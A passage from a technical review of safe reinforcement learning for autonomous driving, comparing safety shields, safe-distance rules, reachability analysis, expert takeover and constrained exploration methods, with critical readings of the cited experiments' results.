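The check covers more time than the half second spanned by its steps, because its rules treat a state with a short time to collision as infeasible even if the collision is several seconds away. The effective look-ahead is therefore half a second plus the rule's threshold. With a three-second threshold, that would be 78 metres at top speed when approaching a stationary car. The lidar's range is only 50 metres, so the vehicle would fail the check as soon as it detected the car.

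Whether the reply works depends on that threshold, which the paper doesn't give. Under the same braking assumption, the threshold must be at least about 1.1 seconds for the penalty to reach an action taken while the vehicle could still stop. With a one-second threshold, the first penalised action would come 33 metres before the stationary car, too late to stop even with full braking.

If the time-to-collision threshold is long enough, the number of steps matters little, because nearly all of the warning comes from the rule. Hu and colleagues suggest adapting the number of steps to the scenario in future work, but varying the threshold might have a larger effect.

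No reasonable threshold for the short-term check covers the decisions that make a long drive different from a short one. If a vehicle stays in the left lane too long before an exit on the right, every state may be feasible until it has to cut across two lanes. The long-term constraint hardly helps either, because discounting gives almost no weight to a collision a minute later.

### Predicting how many steps remain

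A steps-to-cost model learns to estimate how soon the next violation will happen. The policy receives this estimate as an extra input, with no added penalty and no fixed rule for using it. The idea comes from the Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL) framework. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) applied it to driving.

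After each drive, the algorithm goes backward through the recording and labels every state with the number of steps until the next collision or road departure, up to a maximum of 60. If the vehicle hits something at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10. The state at step 20 gets the maximum label, 60, and so does every state in a drive without either event. The algorithm sorts the labels into 30 bins of two steps each, and the model learns to predict a probability for each bin.

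Sixty steps, or six seconds at a tenth of a second per step, is 12 times as far as LSTC's check reaches. No one has to write rules defining danger, but the model needs violations to learn from, so it can't prevent the earliest ones. It also learns from the whole training history, so old recordings of the learner ramming slow cars may make it overestimate the danger of a policy that now brakes for them.

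Keswani and Bhattacharyya want to correct safe learners' tendency to become too cautious after early violations. If the model predicts that a collision is unlikely in the next 60 steps, the learner can try something new. They tested this in the MetaDrive simulator with five algorithms for driving under a cost limit, each with and without the model. The scenarios came from two collections of recorded real traffic, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. Each learner trained for 3.84 million steps with four random seeds, and each collision or road departure added 2 to the cost.

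| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | nuPlan success | nuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

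The model lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons and raised the success rate in six, but it improved both in only four. P3O, a version of PPO with a penalty for cost, was the only algorithm to improve on both measures in both datasets. For TRPO-PID, which combines TRPO with a PID multiplier, the model seems to have reduced excessive caution on the Waymo roads, where many more drives succeeded at nearly the same cost. On the nuPlan roads, adding the model to TRPO-PID more than doubled the cost. CPO became more cautious in both datasets.

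All of these learners were still much less safe than the recorded human drivers, whose replayed drives had an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo roads and 0.07 on the nuPlan roads.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report statistically significant gains with large effect sizes, but their tests compare results across 1,000 scenarios, not across training runs. A significant difference may therefore be specific to the few networks they trained. They also report an effect size of 0.85, on a scale that ends at 1, for the rise in PPO-Lag's success on the Waymo roads from 81% to 90%. If each of the 1,000 scenarios counts once, as a success or a failure, their formula can't give more than about 0.30 for this change. The figure probably covers only the scenarios where the outcome changed.

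The model helped more clearly when the researchers added random noise to the lidar readings. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, while CPO with the model stayed below 3 at every level tested. One prediction takes 52 milliseconds on average, about half of a 0.1-second step. Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider this delay minimal, but it could be a problem in a real car.

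These experiments can't show whether a longer look-ahead helps on long drives, because the recorded routes average only 130 metres for Waymo and 90 metres for nuPlan. A vehicle at 36 km/h travels 60 metres in six seconds, so a six-second look-ahead would cover about half of an average Waymo route.

Unfamiliar traffic reduced the benefit. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained learners on one dataset and tested them on the other, the model improved both success and cost in only two of ten comparisons. For PPO-Lag trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo roads, the model cut the cost from 3.49 to 1.45, but average route completion also fell from 73% to 37%, so the cost relative to distance driven was only about 18% lower.

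## What can stop an unsafe action before the vehicle carries it out?

A shield can block an unsafe action, or an expert driver can take over, before the vehicle carries it out. A penalty changes the policy only after the unsafe action has happened. In several simulator experiments, learners with a shield caused no collisions during training. But they explored less, and some drove dangerously once researchers switched the shield off.

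A shield checks every action the policy chooses before the vehicle carries it out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes shields, which reject or replace an unsafe command, from safety filters, which change it as little as possible, and from runtime assurance, which hands control to a trusted backup. All three need a rule for when to step in and a safe alternative to the unsafe action.

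### How far is a safe distance?

The simplest check is a minimum gap to the car in front. The learner in the earlier example drives at 20 metres a second, 40 metres behind a car going 10 metres a second. Its gap is safe if it could still avoid a collision after the slow car suddenly braked as hard as possible. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, use this formula:

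$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a}+v_f\,t$$

Here v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l the speed of the leading car, a the hardest braking of both and t the reaction time. With their reaction time of 0.32 seconds and the braking of 7 m/s² assumed earlier for a dry road, the learner needs

$$\frac{20^2-10^2}{2\times 7}+20\times 0.32\approx 28\ \text{metres}$$

The 40-metre gap is therefore safe, but it shrinks to 28 metres in 1.2 seconds. From then on, the shield has to make the learner brake or let it change lanes.

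For a lane change, the learner also has to consider the car coming up behind in the left lane. That car is the follower in the formula, and at 25 metres a second it needs a gap of about 24 metres. It also gains 10 metres on the learner during a two-second lane change, so the shield should allow the change only if the car is at least 34 metres back.

The result depends heavily on how hard the cars can brake.

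| Assumed braking of both cars | Smallest safe gap behind the slow car |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 44 m |
| 6 m/s² | 31 m |
| 7 m/s² | 28 m |
| 11.5 m/s² | 19 m |

Krasowski and colleagues assume braking at 11.5 m/s². If the road allowed only 7 m/s², a learner following at 19 metres could hit the stopped car at about 39 km/h, even though the check had classified the gap as safe.

A rule based only on the difference in speed can intervene earlier and still be less safe. Nageshrao and colleagues require a gap of 15 metres plus the distance by which it would shrink in three seconds. In the example, this comes to 45 metres, so a gap of 40 metres already fails the check. But as long as a collision is more than three seconds away, the replacement action is to keep the same speed, so the learner can get to within 30 metres of the slow car without braking. If both cars then brake at 4 m/s², the hardest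 braking in that study, they collide, because the learner needs 50 metres to stop and the slow car needs only 12.5.

### Predicting the other cars

At an intersection, other cars can come from the side, so a minimum gap within one lane isn't enough. Isele and colleagues trained a learner to turn at an intersection without traffic lights, where it could wait or set off with one of three accelerations. For each acceleration, the shield calculated where all vehicles would be until the turn was complete if the other cars kept their speed. It added a margin around each car that grew with time to allow for some braking and accelerating. If the learner's predicted area overlapped with another car's, the shield removed that acceleration from the options, a technique called action masking.

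Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions in 20,000 simulated training trials per network, so the average collision risk per trial was probably below 0.015% in this simulated traffic. They also tried a trained network on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but all the learning took place in simulation.

To keep the calculation manageable, the method assumes that each road user sticks to one manoeuvre for the whole prediction. It also assumes that other drivers try to avoid a crash. In the paper's numerical example, this second assumption widens the effective safety margin, and the chance that a car leaves its margin is at most about 0.9%. If the driver moved toward the learner by the same amount, the upper bound from the same formula would be about 9%.

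### Computing every position a car could reach

Reachability analysis computes every position that other vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and a set of traffic rules, rather than predicting what their drivers will probably do. In the highway experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, the learner chose whether to move one lane left, move one lane right or stay in its lane. A planner turned each choice into possible paths lasting up to 2.7 seconds, and the shield allowed the choice only if at least one path avoided every position that other vehicles could reach.

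These areas grow quickly. A car that can brake or accelerate at 11.5 m/s² could be almost 1 metre from its expected position after 0.4 seconds, 23 metres after two seconds and 144 metres after five. Speed limits and lane rules reduce the area, but in dense traffic a long prediction would soon leave the learner no free road, so the shield can predict only a few seconds ahead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff, 2023) extends the method to continuous steering and acceleration. The policy proposes a two-second trajectory, and the shield changes it to the closest safe one. The shielded learner never caused a collision or left the road during training, while the unshielded learner did one or the other in almost every drive during the first third of its training.

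An older shield assumes that cars ahead may brake as hard as possible but will stay in their lanes. That assumption worked for predictions of 0.4 seconds, but with one-second predictions the shield missed a car changing lanes. In tests with random driving actions, the older shield had more unsafe outcomes the further ahead the vehicle planned, while the reachability shield had none at any planning length.

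Both Munich studies used recorded traffic from German highways. The drives were short, lasting about 12 seconds in the first study and up to 40 seconds in the second.

### Why does every permitted state need a way out?

A safety check that looks only two seconds ahead can still let a vehicle reach a position where it can't avoid a crash. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, towards stationary traffic 61 metres ahead. It will cover 60 metres in the next two seconds, so the check finds no collision. But the vehicle needs 64 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so if the other lanes are full, it can no longer avoid a crash.

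The Munich shields avoid this by allowing a plan only if it ends in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, for example at a safe distance behind the car in front. Wang and Althoff call such a state invariably safe. Krasowski and colleagues test for it by adding full braking to the end of every planned path. The shield checks that this braking would work, though the vehicle doesn't normally carry it out.

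The vehicle therefore always has a safe plan available. In Wang and Althoff's design, each plan covers two seconds and the vehicle replans every 0.4 seconds. If the shield finds a new plan that is safe and ends in an invariably safe state, the vehicle follows it. Otherwise, it continues with the previous plan, which the shield has already checked. In both cases the vehicle is still safe at the next decision, where the same argument applies.

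This matters most on a long drive, where even a small risk at each decision adds up. A vehicle that makes a decision every 0.4 seconds makes 1,550 of them on a 12.4-kilometre route at 20 metres a second. If it has a verified fallback at every decision, the safety guarantee doesn't weaken as the route gets longer, provided its assumptions hold throughout. Wang and Althoff list several earlier shields that guarantee safety only for the next time step or the planned period, so they lack this property.

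*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes model predictive shielding, in which a backup policy takes over whenever the shield cannot certify that the vehicle could recover from the learned action. The choice of backup limits what the learner can try. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such shields evaluate the learner's plan short-sightedly, through the backup manoeuvre. If the only backup is to brake in lane, the shield may block a plan to steer around an obstacle because the vehicle would get too close to stop in time, even if steering would have avoided the obstacle.

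Wang and Althoff left swerving out of their fallback to save computing time. They had found that the set of states from which braking works was about 15% larger than the set from which swerving works. That comparison doesn't show how many states braking and swerving would cover together.

### When does the guarantee fail?

Wang and Althoff's shield guarantees "legal safety", meaning the vehicle causes no collision as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. When they tested it with random driving actions, 11.5% of runs ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. Many of these may have happened because the other cars were replayed from recordings and could not react to the learner. But the guarantee does not cover collisions caused by others, which can injure people on a real road.

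The argument also holds only if the vehicle starts in a safe state. In 16.5% of those runs, the shield found no safe plan for speed and distance at the start, and Wang and Althoff removed these scenarios before training. A learner on a real road might be left without a safe plan if another driver cut in too closely.

The checks were also too slow, taking 473 milliseconds on average when the vehicle had to replan every 400. Wang and Althoff suggest that running all the calculations in C++ would shorten this time.

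The limits for other vehicles also have to be right. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if the limits are too wide, the shield blocks too much of the road, and if they are too narrow, a real car can do something the shield has ruled out.

Finally, a shield can only check an action against the road users it detects. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter that shares a corrupted camera stream or map with the planner can fail at the same time as the planner. If both systems miss a stopped truck, the policy will drive toward it and the shield will allow it. The Munich experiments don't test this, because they take the positions of other vehicles from recordings. Wang and Althoff allow for an error of only 0.1 metres in their own vehicle's position.

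### Eleven networks behind one shield

In June 2026, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* combined a safe-distance check with a reward machine and a mixture of experts. The experts are eleven neural networks that learn by reinforcement, so none of them can drive when training begins.

At each step, the shield checks the distance to the cars in front and behind in the learner's own lane and in the next lane. A table then lists which of four actions are safe: speeding up, keeping the same speed, slowing down or changing lanes. For instance, if only the car in front is too close, the learner may slow down or change lanes.

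The first network chooses among all four actions. If the shield blocks its choice, a network trained on the other three actions chooses. If that choice is also unsafe, a network trained on the remaining two chooses. Covering every combination takes 11 networks: one for all four actions, four for the sets of three, and six for the pairs. Using learned networks as the fallback is meant to avoid the abrupt changes that can occur when control passes from a learned policy to a different kind of controller.

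The reward machine is a small set of states and rules that determines the reward at each stage of the task. The learner earns reward for speed while it keeps its lane or changes lanes at safe distances, and none while a required distance is too short. In the merging and exiting tasks, it also earns reward for completing each stage.

The table shows the share of drives without a collision. The plain check goes through the learner's actions from best to worst, and the vehicle carries out the first safe one. In the adversarial tests, cars in the next lane sometimes forced their way into the learner's lane.

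| Task | Full framework, training | Full framework, tests | Plain check, tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 100% | 92.9% | 38.0% |
| Merging, adversarial | 100% | 95.4% | 89.7% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 100% | 92.7% | 66.6% |

The framework did not achieve this by driving timidly, since it took the exit in 80% of drives in the normal exiting task, compared with 42% for the plain check. In adversarial traffic on a multi-lane road, however, it collided in 13.4% of drives, so the paper's conclusion that driving was collision-free in both training and deployment is too strong.

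The perfect training results in adversarial traffic are hard to reconcile with the test results. Training lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 320 per drive, so it included more than 1,500 drives. If each drive had a 7% risk of collision, the chance of no collisions would be practically zero. Training should also have been more dangerous than testing because it included random actions. The training traffic may have been easier, or the perfect results may cover only part of the training.

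Much of the improvement in the adversarial two-lane task probably came from a better description of the traffic. Adding only the mapping rules to the plain check raised the share of collision-free test drives from 38.0% to 87.5%. Among other things, these rules treat a car near a lane boundary as being in both lanes, so the shield can react sooner when that car cuts in.

The framework does not have a verified safe action for every state. If all four distances are too short, the table lists keeping speed as the safe action, but this would close the gap further if the learner were faster than the car in front. The learner also drove at no more than 10 metres a second in the highway tests, which is slow for a highway. Stopping from that speed at the paper's braking limit of 6 m/s² takes about 8 metres, while stopping from 30 metres a second would take 75 metres. The shield also read the exact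 positions of all vehicles from the simulator, so these results are limited evidence of how a shield that depends on sensors would perform.

### Shields that have to learn

Some methods learn when to step in, so no one has to write a safe-distance rule. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) includes two of them: a safety layer, which corrects the policy's action, and Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy in situations it has learned to treat as risky.

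In the MetaDrive tests by Xuemin Hu and colleagues, both had an average cost only slightly below that of unprotected PPO. Like a cost critic, a learned check needs examples of danger before it can work, which is a serious weakness when it is meant to prevent the first collisions.

The safety layer also assumes that cost changes linearly with the action, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their own method avoids this assumption but requires an expert that can already drive.

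### An expert who takes over

EGPO, a method by Peng and colleagues, checks each of the learner's actions against an expert policy before the vehicle carries it out. The check uses the probability that the expert policy would choose that action. If the probability is high enough, the vehicle carries out the learner's action. Otherwise, it carries out the expert's action instead. The drive then continues, so the learner also gets data on how to recover from a dangerous situation.

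This switch measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger itself. It can block a safe manoeuvre that the expert would seldom use, and it can let through a mistake that the expert would also make. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the expert fails:

$$\text{expected failures}\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right)$$

The left side is the discounted number of failures per drive. On the right, ε is the highest chance that the expert chooses an unsafe action at any step, γ is the discount factor, η is the threshold for accepting the learner's action, and K is the size of the largest set of actions the switch accepts.

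Suppose the expert fails at most once in 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.99, η = 0.1 and K = 1. The expected number of failures is then at most 0.01 if the expert drives alone, and at most 1.1 if the learner drives under supervision. The real number may be much lower, but the bound is a weak guarantee unless the expert hardly ever fails. A higher threshold lowers the bound but leaves the learner fewer actions to explore.

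A poor expert can also prevent the learner from completing its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* tested a takeover method whose expert was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car. In tests of normal exiting, 97.8% of drives avoided collisions, but only 0.1% reached the exit. This expert controls speed and cannot start a lane change, so it could hardly have demonstrated how to leave the highway.

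### Asking for advice when uncertain

In the 2026 method of Abouelazm and colleagues, the learner's own predictions trigger requests for advice. Several parts of its network each predict the range of possible total rewards for every action. If these predictions differ widely, the learner probably lacks experience of the situation. If the predicted outcomes of its chosen action vary a lot at the bad end of the range, the action may be risky even in a familiar situation, for example because a parked truck hides part of the road.

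The learner asks for advice when either of the two signals is unusually high compared with its recent values. The expert then drives for a fixed number of steps, followed by a cooldown period during which the learner can't ask again. Setting both periods to five steps worked best. When the expert drove for only one step at a time, the success rate was no better than without advice, perhaps because one step shows too little of a manoeuvre.

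The expert was CARLA's built-in traffic controller, which has access to the exact state of the road and the other vehicles. The advice budget in the table is the share of training during which the learner could receive advice. Abouelazm and colleagues varied traffic density, with 1.0 as the maximum, and measured success after training, when the expert was no longer available.

| Advice budget | Success, density 0.75 | Success, density 1.0 |
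|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 75%, with early stopping | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The success rate at density 0.75 rose from 0.67 to 0.74 with a 50% budget but fell to 0.64 with a 75% budget. The paper attributes this drop to relying too much on the expert. With early stopping, the expert gave up control as soon as the learner's action looked likely to have the better outcome, and this recovered most of the loss.

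The harm from too much advice is clearer than the benefit from a moderate amount. The gain from moderate advice is about 0.07 over the learner without advice, not much larger than the typical variation of about 0.05 between results, and each method had only three training runs. At the highest density, the gap between the 50% and 75% advice budgets is 0.14, with a variation of only 0.03 to 0.04.

The results also don't show how much safer the exploration was, because Abouelazm and colleagues report success after training rather than collisions during it. Advice is weaker protection than a shield. During a cooldown, the learner drives alone, however uncertain it is. Because it compares its uncertainty with recent values, it may not ask for advice in a dangerous situation early in training, when it is uncertain about almost everything.

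After training, the researchers tested a simple stopping rule in place of the expert. The vehicle braked to a stop whenever its risk estimate was higher than 90% of the values from a separate set of drives. Success at a density of 0.75 rose slightly, to 0.76.

All the tests took place at single intersections without signals, and the learner controlled only acceleration while another program steered. A long drive would contain many such intersections. With a 74% chance of success at each, the vehicle would get through five in a row only about 22% of the time.

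### Does the protection narrow exploration?

At the start of training, Krasowski and colleagues' shielded learners changed lanes about once per drive, compared with five times for the unshielded learners. By the end, both groups changed lanes in about one drive in five, so the shield doesn't seem to have reduced lane changes in the long run.

They also tested most of their learners with and without the shield. In each cell, the first figure is for a network with a memory of earlier steps and the second is for a network without that memory.

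| Training | Test | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No shield | 1.3%, 0.8% | 95%, 97% |
| Shield | Shield | 0%, 0% | 88%, 75% |
| No shield | Shield | 0%, 0% | 87%, 87% |
| Shield | No shield | 23%, 27% | about 70%, about 36% |

The network with a memory reached the goal less often because the shield was on during the test. Training with the shield made almost no difference to how often it arrived. For the other network, training with the shield lowered the share of drives that reached the goal from 87% to 75%, possibly because the shield narrowed its exploration.

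In theory, a shield need not lower a learner's eventual performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect safety filter, which blocks an action only if it would take the vehicle out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. If training starts inside that set and the learning algorithm converges, the learner eventually does as well as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on. In tests on the robot tasks of Safety Gymnasium, learners with a filter had no safety violations during training, and their final performance equaled or exceeded that of learners without one.

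Real traffic shields fall short of this ideal because they have to allow for uncertainty. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their shield blocks some actions known to be safe, so the final policy may not be the best. Krasowski (2024) warns in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that if safety isn't defined precisely enough, the shield may be able to verify only a trivial action, such as standing still at an urban intersection.

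One possible remedy is to enlarge the permitted set during training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a small safe set and uses new data to propose a larger one. It accepts the larger set only if it passes a certification test on separate data, so the learner can reach new states without first taking an unchecked risk. The method requires a particular mathematical structure and was not developed specifically for driving.

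### What happens when the protection ends?

In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, learners trained with a shield collided in 23% to 27% of tests when tested without it, compared with about 1% for learners trained without a shield. The shielded learners had never experienced the dangerous situations they now got into, so they had not learned to handle them.

How the learner is rewarded helps to explain this. Suppose the learner is so close to the slow car that the shield allows only braking. The vehicle then brakes even if the learner proposes accelerating, because the shield intervenes. In the set-up of Oh and colleagues, both proposals earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer braking. This does no harm while the shield is on, but without it, accelerating causes a crash. Masking leads to a similar problem, because the learner never tries the blocked actions and so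 never learns how bad they are.

The simplest remedy is to leave the shield on permanently. If training takes place in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody, another option is to train without the shield and add it for the real drive. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, learners trained this way caused no collisions when the shield was on, and they reached the goal at least as often as learners trained with it, apart from a difference of less than one percentage point. Training with the shield needed a third as many steps, but each step took about 49 times as long, so training took about 16 times as long overall. Training without the shield doesn't help a learner that has to explore on a real road.

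*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes making the policy itself safer by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that move its actions toward the nearest safe ones. The experiments include simulated racing, but they don't show whether the method would work during exploration, because the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data.

If the expert drives well, the learner may collect more reward by doing something dangerous to provoke a takeover than by driving itself. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues limit the number of takeovers per drive with a Lagrange multiplier. They found the ordinary multiplier highly unstable, so they used a PID multiplier, which made learning steadier. A multiplier still reacts late, but here the delay causes extra takeovers rather than extra collisions.

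### Learning from crashes that never happened

Blocking an unsafe action prevents a crash, but it also keeps the learner from receiving the penalty that would teach it to avoid that action. Nageshrao and colleagues solve this by recording the blocked action as if it had ended in a collision. If the learner proposes a lane change into another car, for example, the algorithm stores the lane change with the penalty for a crash. It separately stores the safer action that the vehicle carries out instead, along with the reward that action earned.

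However, the learner also copies the shield's mistakes. If the check blocks a harmless action, the algorithm still records a crash, and the learner may become too cautious. In the example with the slow car, the rule requires a 45-metre gap, although 28 metres would be enough with good brakes.

EGPO offers another way to learn from prevented crashes. In states where the expert took over, it raises the predicted value of the expert's action and lowers the predicted value of the actions the learner would choose. The learner can also train on failures that others stage away from the road.

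In the simulated highway experiments of Nageshrao and colleagues, the learner without a safety check never learned a decent policy and kept crashing, while the one with the check learned to drive. They did not test the check without the imaginary crashes, so it isn't clear how much these contributed. After training, they continued to record blocked actions and retrained the network on them. The check then intervened less often, but interventions never fell to zero.

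## How can a vehicle explore more without leaving safe states?

A vehicle can explore more by seeking out unfamiliar actions while limiting how much predicted harm it accepts. In simulated driving tests, one such method, COX-Q, cut unsafe events during training by about half to two thirds compared with similar exploration without the limit, but more than 1,100 still occurred in each scenario. Other methods add a reward for unfamiliar trajectories that pass a safety score, set intermediate goals, or make the policy less random when it is uncertain. None of these methods keeps the vehicle in safe states throughout training.

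### Why a cautious learner needs some optimism

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a cautious learner can get stuck in a small maze with two paths to the goal. The short path has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and the long path always has the same acceptable cost. A learner trained to avoid the worst outcomes should take the long path. But when the chance of the high cost was small enough, it took neither. The paper attributes this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which the learner never corrected because it didn't explore enough.

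Their method, ORAC, trains several networks to predict cost and treats disagreement among them as a sign of missing experience. When it explores, it uses an optimistic estimate:

$$\text{optimistic cost}=\text{mean}-\beta\times\text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose five networks predict costs of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for the long path, and the limit is 0.9. The mean of 1.0 is over the limit. But the standard deviation is 0.28, and subtracting three of them (β = 3) gives an optimistic estimate of 0.15, which is under the limit, so the learner tries the path. After a few trials the predictions should move closer together, and the optimistic estimate approaches the true cost. For reward, ORAC adds the standard deviation instead of subtracting it.

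In traffic, an optimistic guess can lead to a collision. Li, Kooij and Spaan note that ORAC does not enforce the cost limit while it collects data. Their method, constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning (COX-Q), restricts both the direction and the size of exploration.

### When more reward means more danger

COX-Q starts from the action at the centre of the policy's distribution and shifts it toward actions that look better under the optimistic estimates. To choose the direction, it calculates how fast predicted reward and cost change with each part of the action (the gradients).

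Suppose the learner is close behind the slow car, the left lane is free, and the predicted cost is already over the limit. The gradients might be:

| | Per unit of acceleration | Per unit of steering left |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward, g_r | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted cost, g_c | 2 | −1 |

Accelerating raises both reward and cost, while steering left raises the reward and lowers the cost. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5, the usual compromise is

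$$g=g_r-0.5\,g_c=(1,\ 1.5)$$

Moving in this direction changes the predicted cost at a rate of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5, so the vehicle would get into more danger. COX-Q removes the part of the direction that raises the cost:

$$g^*=g-\frac{0.5}{2^2+1^2}\,g_c=(0.8,\ 1.6)$$

The predicted cost now stays the same, because 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 1.6 = 0, and the predicted reward still rises. Compared with the compromise, the learner accelerates less and steers more. COX-Q makes a similar correction if the compromise would lower the reward. (The example assumes that the policy varies acceleration and steering equally. Otherwise, the calculation weights them by how much each varies.)

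In this example, any multiplier between 0 and 0.6 gives the same corrected direction. The correction can therefore make up for a multiplier that is still too low early in training, if the cost gradient is right.

### How far to shift the action

If the predicted cost is below the limit, COX-Q follows the reward gradient but shortens the step to keep the predicted cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the predicted cost is 0.7, so the cost can rise by at most 0.3. With the same gradients, a full step of g_r = (2, 1) would raise it by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The learner can take at most a tenth of that step, which adds 0.2 to the acceleration and 0.1 to the steering.

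If the predicted cost is over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the learner takes no step. If the shift would lower the cost, the learner takes the largest step the method allows.

This rule can be very sensitive to small errors. The corrected direction in the first example keeps the optimistic cost constant, but the step length depends on the mean cost, whose gradient may differ slightly. The learner takes the full step if the mean cost falls slightly in that direction, and no step if it rises slightly. Li, Kooij and Spaan describe a related problem near the best action, where the step can jump back and forth and act like extra noise. They normally counter this by adjusting the maximum step to the recent cost. They switched this adjustment off in the driving tests because their very low cost limit would have caused it to reduce the deliberate exploration to zero.

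COX-Q restricts only the deliberate part of exploration, so the vehicle still samples its actions at random around the policy's usual choice when the step is zero.

### Fewer unsafe events, but still thousands

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q in three SMARTS scenarios. In one, the vehicle overtakes a slow car on a two-lane highway. In the other two, it makes an unprotected left turn at an intersection or a T-junction and then changes lanes. It chooses an action every quarter of a second, and each drive lasts at most a minute.

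In each cell, the first figure is the number of collisions and road departures in 512,000 training steps, leaving out the first 5,120. The second is the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 3,697, 331 | 4,969, 183 | 5,513, 195 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,570, 194 | 1,755, 33 | 1,965, 55 |
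| CAL | 1,544, 186 | 739, 23 | 1,675, 36 |
| TQC-ORAC | 3,215, 97 | 3,589, 18 | 3,837, 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665, 99 | 1,123, 12 | 1,794, 21 |

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that reuses old data, and CAL is a related method with deliberately high cost estimates. The researchers built TQC-ORAC, their own version of ORAC, because the original code was not available and their first attempt to reproduce it did not give stable results. TQC-ORAC uses the same kind of prediction networks as COX-Q, so the last two rows mainly compare the exploration rules. At the T-junction, COX-Q reduced unsafe events from 3,837 to 1,794, which is still about one every 70 seconds of simulated driving.

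CAL had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but more test collisions. The better choice depends on how much the trained vehicle will drive. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL and 10 fewer collisions and road departures in 2,000 test drives. At that rate, it would take about 77,000 drives for the collisions and road departures avoided to equal the extra unsafe events in training. In the overtaking task, where the difference in tests was much larger, it would take about 2,700.

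These estimates are uncertain because the researchers trained each method only once. Even if training runs didn't vary, the difference between 23 and 12 test collisions at the intersection could be due to chance. CAL's prediction networks also differ from those of COX-Q, so the lower number of test collisions may not be due to exploration. In the paper's robot experiments, the networks accounted for most of the improvement in reward.

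No method came close to meeting the cost limit. Each collision, road departure or instance of driving in the wrong direction adds a cost of 10, and the limit is 0.01 per drive, which allows two such events in 2,000 drives. In tests, COX-Q had 14 events at the intersection, 21 at the T-junction and 103 when overtaking. The paper attributes the poor overtaking results to other simulated cars changing lanes instantly and without signalling.

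COX-Q limits exploration using cost estimates that it is still learning, and these are often too low early in training. The low estimates were the main obstacle in robot navigation tasks where costs were rare. In those tasks, reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps, and the exploration rule made little difference.

The researchers also tried assigning a cost to a short time to collision, which resembles the feasibility rules of Xuemin Hu and colleagues. The learner improved faster at first than with the simple cost but ended up performing worse. The researchers suggest that such rules cover only some kinds of danger and may restrict exploration.

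### A bonus for trajectories that are new and safe

A learner can also plan an unfamiliar trajectory, check it against a safety score, and earn a bonus only if the trajectory passes. *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to improve a network that first learned by imitation. The network takes camera images, a written command and the vehicle's state, and plans the next four seconds of driving. It also predicts the camera and depth images that would follow.

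Because the network learned from recorded expert driving, its image predictions tend to be less certain for trajectories unlike those in the recordings. Sheng and colleagues measure this uncertainty as entropy and rescale it to a novelty bonus b between 0 and 1. The reward for a trajectory is

$$R=\begin{cases}\text{PDMS}+\lambda b & \text{if PDMS}>\delta\\ \text{PDMS} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

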